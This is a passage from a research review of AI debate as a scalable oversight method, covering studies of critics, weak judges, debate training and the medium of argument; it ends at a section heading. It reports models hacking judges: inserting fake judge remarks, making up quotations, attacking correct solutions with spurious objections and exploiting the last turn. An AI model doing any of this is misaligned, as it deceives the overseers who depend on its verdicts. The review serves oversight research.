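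Debate looks better when the AI chooses its own side, as it would in training. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge was slightly worse at recognising right choices but much better at recognising wrong ones.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes tests with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model answered a question, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both copies then made two speeches, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge saw speeches only from the copy that had written the answer. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a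 new grid.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of the judge's approvals that are right with the share of correct answers that it approves. The score for incorrect answers is calculated in the same way from the judge's rejections. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 43 out of 100.

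The researchers also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
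| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to report its disagreement as evidence in itself. The small models whose accuracy fell after debates in the trial by Carro and colleagues may have had the same problem.

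In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Debate also helped the most capable pairs, so with only five pairs, general ability could also explain the result. The size of the gain also depends on how the instructions are worded. With a simpler prompt, the lead for the first pair in the table fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The improvement came mainly from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, while the share of right answers that it rejected stayed about the same. Catching more wrong answers is more useful for training than accepting more right ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

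With a critic present, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. This suggests that the critic's ability limits what debate can add at test time, at least when the critic is free to agree and so acts more like a second examiner than an opponent. On these tasks, a good critic can point to an input on which the program fails or a grid cell that breaks the rule. A critic of a 1,000-step argument may be unable to point to anything so definite, even if it is sure the conclusion is wrong.

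Errors in the answer key can also distort such results, because they penalise a judge for following a sound objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a related post, reports that the labels in several datasets were often wrong, so the researchers corrected one dataset and abandoned others.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Because training is expensive, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, given the exchange about it. To imitate a critic with more training, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate. They also gave more weight to answers and rebuttals that led to high estimates.

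The experiment covered 28 questions drawn from programming problems, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. On the programming problems, selecting answers the judge favoured lowered accuracy, an effect called judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by 20 points even without a critic.

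Selecting the strongest critiques, however, was hardly any better than using ordinary ones. If this held up, it would be a problem for debate, which relies on competition to improve both sides. But the estimates were noisy, the critics could not reason privately, and selecting from a fixed pool applies much weaker pressure than training. Arcadia Alignment treats the question as open.

One of the published examples shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A program had to compute the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6 moves, but the true average is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other.

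In one critique, the critic tried this case and mistakenly agreed that the answer was 6, and the program kept a 59% chance of winning. In another, the critic gave the answer to the same case as 4, and the program's chance fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample. The case does show that the program is wrong, but the judge accepted the critic's answer of 4, which is also wrong.

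The method is too costly for long debates. Three turns took more than 52,000 texts and about $500 per question, and a fourth turn with 20 options would bring the total to about a million texts.

### Training the debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an early success in training debaters. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and each gave two speeches about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the trials by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The debaters practised against themselves and learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in their side. This made the judge four percentage points more accurate, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were right. Training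 consultants the same way brought no improvement.

But most of debate's nine-point lead over ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer. Neither consultant had seen the other's argument, so most of the benefit came from reading both cases, and refutation contributed little. Refutation would matter much more in a debate over a long argument, because the opponent has to show that a particular step is wrong.

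In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns from an AI judge's rewards. Reward hacking is learning to raise the reward by exploiting errors in it, and judge hacking is one form of this.

In this protocol, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge gives eight verdicts. If six favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not change during training. The judge solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model starts slightly below that level but soon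 exceeds it.

The researchers compared training Alice with a critic to training her alone against the same judge and to training her on the true answers. On problems not used in training, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the true answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

The two-point gain is small, but the difference after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training when there was a critic, but fell without one, even as her reward kept rising. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

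#### How well the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. Let TN be the number of wrong answers that it rejects and FP the number that it accepts. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A lenient judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 60 right solutions and 6 wrong ones. Both give 79 correct verdicts, but the lenient judge has an MCC of 0.34 and the stricter one 0.51, because the lenient judge misses most of the wrong solutions.

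When Alice trained alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily. She learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

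In an experiment with less training data, Alice's ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical ability did, which suggests why judge hacking is so easy to learn. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a judge tends to make the same errors on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

The judge limited Bob's own progress. Bob learned to judge solutions well when the researchers trained him directly on whether they were right, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore be able to detect a wrong answer but unable to convince the judge that it is wrong.

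Kenton and colleagues also tested a critic that did not learn, and in these preliminary runs Alice did no better than when she trained alone. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that stronger critiques add little. A likely explanation is that training gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it on every question, while selecting among 50 answers to one question does not.

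The main comparison uses three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. So far, the result covers one model family and one kind of mathematics. Guan and Hou, who trained much smaller models with prover-estimator debate, saw almost no change in how the prover behaved.

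### Why critiques have a word limit

The DeepMind result depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, adds that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. If Bob wins whatever she writes, a correct solution gets her no more reward than a wrong one, so she has nothing to learn from.

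The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a debater went over. Accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

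The 150-word limit restricts what Bob can explain, but he can still think privately for as long as he likes. At about 30 words per step, he can explain about five steps. That is enough for a critique such as "the third line divides by a number that could be zero". It may be too little to show that Alice overlooked a case, because Bob has to describe the case, prove that the problem allows it and show that it changes the answer. A shift in the meaning of a word is just as hard to expose briefly, as OpenAI's trials with human debaters showed. If Bob runs out of space, a flawed solution may win, and training then rewards it.

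Alice's solution has no such limit, so the imbalance gets worse as arguments get longer. A protocol that narrows the dispute could avoid this, because Bob would need only a few words in each round to say which part is wrong. That would take more rounds than the DeepMind researchers used, and Alice would have to commit to separate sub-claims. The protocol also assumes that the flaw lies in one place.

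The researchers tried a simple version of structured argument, without a critic. They told Alice to write numbered steps and limited the length of each one, hoping to make the judge's work easier. Her accuracy peaked lower than with free text and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format left her less capacity for the mathematics. This single, preliminary result suggests that breaking an argument into small pieces may lower accuracy, an effect the theory leaves out.

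### A critic that exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with less reassuring results. It also used mathematics problems, a weaker judge and a single model in both roles. The proposer's answers became more accurate during training, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more in debate than in consultancy. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and then attack it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

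Alice's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because Alice needs only a better chance of winning with a right answer than with a wrong one. Suppose the judge starts by accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and ends by accepting 20% and 5%. Alice is still more likely to win with a right answer, although the advantage has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15. But the judge's verdicts have become much less useful for telling whether a particular solution is correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the MCC would fall from 0.61 to 0.23.

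Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind what Bob does in training as long as Alice's first answer improves, because they say developers would keep only that answer in deployment. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the best case he can, whatever the facts. But Buhl and colleagues' safety case also relies on debates about the system's work during deployment, and the verdicts in those debates have to be right.

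Kenton and colleagues see task difficulty as a key difference between the two experiments. In the concurrent study, the model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could recognise most of the right answers. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that study's researchers handicapped their model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's parameters.

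These differences may explain part of the contrast, but the word limit seems at least as important. Critics in the concurrent study could write up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words, and DeepMind's own critic dominated the debate when nothing restrained it. Speaking last can't fully explain the contrast, since Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, only a run with the same models and different word limits could show how much the limit matters.

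### Extra rounds before a judge

In 2024, neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns in a debate made much difference to a capable AI judge. The later experiments tested the value of a rebuttal more directly.

| Experiment | Judge | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Five models, all weaker than the debaters | No measurable change in the judge's score |
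| Arcadia Alignment | Gives its verdict in one word | More accurate answers on programming and puzzles, less accurate on formal proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Reasons at length | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | No private reasoning, fewer than 50 words | More accurate answers and a more reliable judge |

In the first of these experiments, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases where debate helped. The critic's opening statement alone produced the whole gain. The researchers note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

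DeepMind's weakened judge had little chance of solving the problems alone. It was easy to fool when it saw only a critique, and Bob learned to bluff by making up quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the question. When Alice could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. She also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob of misconduct, neither of which is good argument. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in the trials with hidden stories, would stop Bob's false quotations with less computation than another round.

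An extra round may therefore help most when the judge can't tell on its own whether an objection is sound, but the evidence for this is mixed. Arcadia Alignment saw much the same pattern on programming problems when it let the judge reason before answering. The two judges that gained nothing from a critic's opening statement also gained nothing from rebuttals.

Unlike the rounds of the halving protocol, these extra rounds didn't narrow the dispute. Each rebuttal answered a critique of the whole solution, and the judge still had to consider the whole solution afterwards. The weak results for rebuttals therefore don't show that rounds are useless for long arguments. The experiments also give no evidence that models would use rounds well in long arguments, since the solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full.

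### Right answers and sound reasoning

In both mathematics experiments, the researchers measured success by final answers. DeepMind also instructed its judge to rule on the final answer alone, so Bob is supposed to lose even if he finds a real gap in a solution that ends with the right number.

This makes the judge's task harder, because checking the disputed step is no longer enough. A solution with a bad step may still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's objection may have to solve the problem again to reach a verdict. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

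It also means that the accuracy figures put only an upper limit on rigour. A completely sound solution ends in the right answer, so at most 74.7% of Alice's solutions at the peak were sound, and the true share could be much lower. Chapra and colleagues, who tested other models on simpler tasks, found a wrong step in the working behind 14.5% of correct final answers. A similar share here would be far larger than the two-point gain from debate. The number of sound solutions could have risen or fallen while accuracy rose.

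There is some reason to expect an improvement. Late in training, one of Bob's two main strategies was to point out steps Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, and the judge found this convincing. That gives Alice a reason to fill the gaps even though the official rule ignores them. Bob's other strategy, quibbling about the wording of the problem (for instance, whether a number had to be real), rarely won him a majority of the verdicts.

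Of the tasks in these experiments, only the Lean proofs require every step to be valid for the result to be correct. On that task, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered the accuracy of the selected proofs, and giving the model more time to think worked better than debate. This evidence is weak because there were so few theorems and the debaters could not reason privately, but it is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how debate affects the soundness of a whole argument.

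For competition problems, checking the final answer is a reasonable substitute for checking the reasoning, because a serious mistake usually changes the number at the end. A report on a research project has no such number, and its conclusion is only as reliable as the steps behind it. To test whether debate training carries over to such reports, researchers could reward debaters for the validity of the disputed step, then compare the trained model's solutions with marks that mathematicians had given to every step. Such marking is too slow for training, as the experience of Pandit and colleagues shows, but practical for a final test.

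## Written and spoken argument

In AI debate experiments, the debaters almost always write and the judge reads. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines debate as a game in which the judge uses a transcript. Nobody appears to have published a test of spoken AI debate as a method of oversight. The closest system is DeepDebater, which Roush, Gonier and colleagues describe in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025). It competes in policy debate, a contest between two teams, and turns its speeches into synthetic audio with an animated face. Its developers built it to win debates rather than to help a judge find the right answer.

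The evidence on speech is indirect. It comes from experiments on how people take in written and spoken messages, and from tests of AI voice assistants. Almost none of these experiments included an opponent who could reply.

### What a written record allows

*Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important* points out that readers, unlike listeners, can set their own pace and go back to check a passage. For a judge, going back may matter more than the pace. If Alice changes what she means by "attendance" partway through her argument, a judge with a transcript can compare the two uses side by side, but a listener has to remember the exact wording of the first, perhaps an hour later. A written record also lets Bob quote Alice word for word or refer to step 412 by its number, and software can confirm that his quotations are genuine.

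The difference grows with the length of the argument. In one experiment from the 1970s, an actor took about seven minutes to deliver 955 words. At that pace, an argument of 1,000 steps with 30 words each would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes to hear. A recording would let the judge replay a step, but the judge would have to find it first.

### Easy and difficult arguments

That experiment is the best evidence on how the medium affects a difficult argument. Chaiken (1975) reported it in her master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*. She and her supervisor, Alice Eagly, appear to have published the same study in 1976.

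The 252 students in the main experiment first read about a company that had not paid its unionised workers their Christmas bonus. They then received a case for the company, supposedly prepared by a law student. Half got an easy version, and half got a difficult one that made the same three arguments in longer sentences with rarer words. Some read the case, some heard a recording, and some watched a video. Readers had seven minutes, about as long as the recordings lasted. Another 47 students gave their opinions without receiving any case. The table shows how much more the main groups favoured the company than these 47 students did, on a 15-point scale.

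| Version | Writing | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Difficult | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Video was the most persuasive medium for the easy version, and writing for the difficult one. This pattern was highly significant, but each figure comes from only 42 people. Between pairs of media, only the difference between writing and audio for the difficult version was significant at Chaiken's strict 1% level.

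Readers also remembered more of the arguments, recalling 2.4 on average, compared with 2.0 for listeners and 1.9 for viewers. Memory was only part of the explanation, because students who found the experience unpleasant changed their opinions less, even after Chaiken allowed for how much they remembered. The difficult version was especially unpleasant to hear or watch. People may therefore resist a hard spoken argument partly because it is tiresome to follow.

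Chaiken measured persuasion, and the dispute had no right answer to check the students' opinions against. The background sheet briefly gave three of the union's arguments, but nobody replied to the law student's case. Still, the results suggest a danger for debate. If Alice's false claim is simple and Bob's refutation is intricate, speech will probably favour Alice, and Bob has a better chance in writing.

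Earlier experiments that Chaiken reviewed had found a similar pattern in comprehension, with people understanding more by reading than by listening mainly when the material was difficult. In one of them, skilled speakers made difficult material easier to understand, though people still understood it better by reading. A textbook chapter, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), also states that writing allows closer attention to the content, but adds that the link between comprehension and persuasion is not straightforward.

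### Memory limits in listening

Cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on the limits of working memory, offers an explanation. People can hold only a little new information in mind at once. Spoken words disappear, so a listener has to remember what was said earlier while taking in what comes next. Researchers call the resulting loss of learning the transient information effect.

*Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect* (Leahy and Sweller, 2011) reports two experiments on the effect, the first with only 24 primary school pupils. In their follow-up, *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, people interpreted a contour map with the help of spoken or written explanations. Long explanations worked better in writing, but speech worked better once they were short enough, presumably because people could keep looking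 at the map while they listened. The researchers had to shorten the spoken text twice before this advantage appeared.

Listeners can follow speech better when they control its pace. *The impact of the transient information effect on multimedia learning efficiency* found that long, complex speech accompanying a diagram hurt learning, and that breaking it into segments or letting learners set the pace helped. The participants were learning new material rather than judging a dispute, but a judge who has to compare step 412 of a spoken argument with step 17 also has to remember one thing while hearing another.

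Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found that readers scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher than listeners overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers and listeners did equally well on questions about what a text stated outright, but readers led by 0.36 standard deviations on questions that required an inference, enough for the average reader to outscore about 64% of listeners. Judging an argument depends mostly on inference, so the small overall difference understates the advantage of putting arguments in writing.

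Reading had a reliable advantage over listening only when readers could set their own pace, so a judge who reads a debate that scrolls past at a fixed speed might do no better than one who listens to it.

Listeners can also ask the speaker to repeat a point, but only if they notice that they have stopped following. The evidence conflicts on whether they do notice. In *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, Kasper and Morris tested 24 business lecturers and graduate students. The participants understood messages better by reading than by listening, but did not find the spoken ones harder. Chaiken's students, however, reported more trouble with the difficult version when they heard or watched it than when they read it.

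### Voice, manner and live questions

Live speech lets a judge ask a question as soon as a doubt arises, and it gives a human speaker little time to prepare an evasive answer that is consistent with everything said before. The speaker's voice and manner may also reveal uncertainty.

But a speaker's manner can also mislead. Chaiken had her actor deliver the same words once confidently and once hesitantly. The students rated him as more expert when he sounded confident, although the confident delivery did not change their opinions significantly more. An AI debater's voice is even less informative, since speech software can make any sentence sound confident, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

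Video also gives the judge a face to react to. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* reports political scientist James Druckman's analysis of a Kennedy-Nixon debate, which found that television viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits than radio listeners did. The 2016 textbook chapter advises well-liked speakers to appear live or on video, and less popular ones to use writing or audio. A judge trying to decide which debater is right therefore has a reason to avoid video.

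Video probably has only a modest effect on opinions compared with text. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments on political messages. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it. But co-author David Rand told MIT News that the video was "not much more persuasive than reading text". Political messages usually need little step-by-step reasoning, so they resemble Chaiken's easy version more than her difficult one. The small difference between video and text may therefore not hold for arguments that are hard to follow.

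### Reasoning aloud

AI systems have reasoned much worse in live speech than in text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems and several text models on 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, reworded to sound natural when spoken. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems. GPT-realtime is OpenAI's voice system, and the "cascade" is an experimental system in which GPT-5 reasons in text while a second model turns its reasoning into speech.

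| Task | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice | Cascade, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| Finding details in a long document | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Factual questions | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| Web research | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 27.0 |

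Lin and colleagues explain the gap by comparing text to drafting and speech to a live performance. A text model can try several approaches and correct itself before it answers, while a live voice system has to start speaking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. None of the voice systems that responded within 1.5 seconds averaged more than 11%.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of speech alone. GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, averaged only about five points more than GPT-realtime. So most of GPT-5's lead probably comes from its greater ability and its time to reason rather than from its use of text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they compared systems with different designs and cannot isolate the effect of the medium. They also tested systems available in 2025, and voice systems may have improved a good deal since.

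The cascade shows that separating reasoning from speaking can recover much of the loss, but rewording creates new errors. It scored 15.7 points lower in mathematics than GPT-5 did in text. It almost always failed to find details in a long document, because that task required exact wording and the second model paraphrased. It also contradicted itself and stated unsupported facts more often than the other systems did. GPT-realtime had a different weakness. It would continue fluently to a wrong answer, and a judge could easily mistake that fluency for competence.

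Debaters could avoid most of these problems by writing a complete speech and having software read it out word for word, much as DeepDebater does. The judge could then have the exact text too. A transcript of the audio would be riskier. Lin and colleagues measured word error rates of 7.5% to 19.8% in automatic transcripts of the systems' speech, and a single missing "not" can reverse a step in an argument.

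### Persuasion by volume

Text has its own danger because AI systems can produce so much of it so quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text-chat conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of the conversations, the persuader tried to change a participant's view on a British policy question, typically over six turns and 14 minutes.

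The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

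Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The limit cut their factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

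Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for audio, video or face-to-face conversation. Their figures suggest that speech would narrow the gap. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and Chaiken's actor spoke about four times as fast. Speaking would not make an AI system faster, and it would need about two minutes to read out one of its usual replies.

These results weaken the case for text as a safeguard. The participants could check the written text but mostly failed to spot its false claims. However, they had no opponent to point out errors and no reason beyond their own interest to look for them. In a debate, Bob can quote a false claim and refute it. But refuting 37 claims takes far more words than asserting them, so Alice could win by making more claims than Bob can refute, unless the protocol limits how much she can write or makes her stand by each claim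 separately.

### Judging a long argument

A judge of a long argument should have a written record, because the evidence for speech is strongest where the argument is short or easy. Live questions might still be a useful addition. The debaters could submit written cases with numbered steps, which the judge would read without a time limit. The judge would then question the debaters about a few disputed steps. Their answers would be added to the record, and the judge would decide with the full text to hand. Each spoken answer could be short enough to hold in working memory.

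Simply reading the written cases aloud would probably add little. *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* (Clinton-Lisell, 2023) reviewed studies of people who read and listened at the same time. Those who could read at their own pace gained no reliable benefit from the audio.

Evidence on whether judges' questions help is mixed, and it comes from written exchanges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and colleagues thought their judges' questions helped explain why debate worked in their trial and not in the earlier ones by Parrish and colleagues. They also cited their longer debates and their judges' lack of access to the story. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, questions made no difference to accuracy.

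Questioning an AI debater also differs from questioning a person, because time pressure doesn't constrain a model that can reply in under a second. A better way to prevent evasion is to limit what the debater knows when it answers, which works equally well in text and speech. Cross-examination does this by putting the question to an earlier copy of the debater.

Forcing quick spoken answers could even favour the dishonest side. Bob may need time to work out exactly why a step fails, while Alice needs only a plausible reply. If the judge wants to hear the answers, the debaters should still be able to reason in text before they speak.

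Experimenters could test the effect of the medium by adapting Chaiken's design. Some judges would read an AI debate and others would hear it as synthetic speech, with the honest debater's refutation in either an easy or a difficult version. If her results hold for AI debate, honest debaters who give the difficult version will lose many more debates when judges hear it than when they read it.

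## Narrowing disputes and checking steps by machine

Even with a complete written record, a judge may not have time to read a 1,000-step argument. Debate can avoid most of that reading by narrowing the dispute to one step. Several other designs are also meant to reduce how much the judge has to read, and some of them don't use an opponent.

### Models that look for the crux together

In a standard debate, each model has to defend its answer to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the models change their answers. Two models with different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, which is the premise, inference or sub-question on which their disagreement depends. Each then states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker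 model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers used expert-level multiple-choice questions from three collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models began with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the judges and the three collections.

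| How the judge decided | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| After a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| After reading separate arguments from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| After disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |

The reported gain of 12.9% means that disagreement resolution scored 12.9 percentage points higher than debate. Much of that gap is due to debate's poor score. Compared with two separate arguments, disagreement resolution gained five points overall and lost slightly with GPT-4o and Claude. Always taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a judge may not know which model is stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude, cooperation beat debate only when the judge was weak, and scored about three points lower than debate with stronger judges.

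The results also provide little evidence on whether a weak judge can settle a crux, because hardly any debates reached one. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed on an answer to 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted 605 of those answers. Accuracy was 62%, so on more than a third of the questions the two models probably agreed on a wrong answer, although one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

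#### If one model is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions. They consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test one.

Their own figures suggest that cooperation is more vulnerable. When GPT-4o held the right answer, it yielded in about 86% of turns, about as often as when it held a wrong one. Kimi K2, the steadiest of the four models, gave up a right answer in about 27% of turns. A dishonest partner could exploit this by never giving way. If Kimi had a 27% chance of yielding in each turn, it would still hold the right answer after five turns only about 21% of the time. This is a crude estimate, because the rates come from exchanges with sincere partners and the turns are unlikely to be independent. But once the honest model has yielded, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement offers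 little protection.

In a debate, the honest model can't concede, so the judge still sees its objection. The judge may still get the answer wrong, as these judges did about half the time. Debate therefore needs one honest debater and a competent judge, while disagreement resolution needs two honest models. A safer mix of the two might let the models look for the crux together but forbid them to change their answers, so that the judge always rules on the crux.

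### Criticising the criticism

Debate has the opposite problem when a critic refuses to drop a bad objection. In one of the training experiments on mathematics, the critic learned to win by calling correct solutions wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that discourages invented faults.

Experts marked a set of proofs as complete and rigorous (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). The researchers then trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and predict its mark, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its mark and the experts'. But the critic could still earn the full reward if it correctly gave a flawed proof 0 but described a flaw that didn't exist. So they trained a second critic, again on expert marks, to judge whether the problems the first one listed were real and justified its mark. They multiplied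 the first critic's reward by the second critic's score, so the first critic could now earn nothing for a correct mark with an invented reason.

The average quality of the first critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. But the second critic measured that quality, and its scores had also been part of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the first critic learning what the second critic scores highly.

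The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. The proof counts for 76% of its reward and the self-assessment for 24%. For a worthless proof, the model receives nothing if it rates the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws.

For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

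The second critic is closer to a referee than to a debater because its reward depends on its accuracy, although Li and colleagues call this kind of training debate-like. It can examine only the objections that the first critic raises. If all 64 critiques share a blind spot, a proof with that kind of flaw will pass every time.

The critics also read each proof in full, so their work still grows with the length of the proof. But the method saves people from marking every proof, and it replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training.

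### Proof assistants

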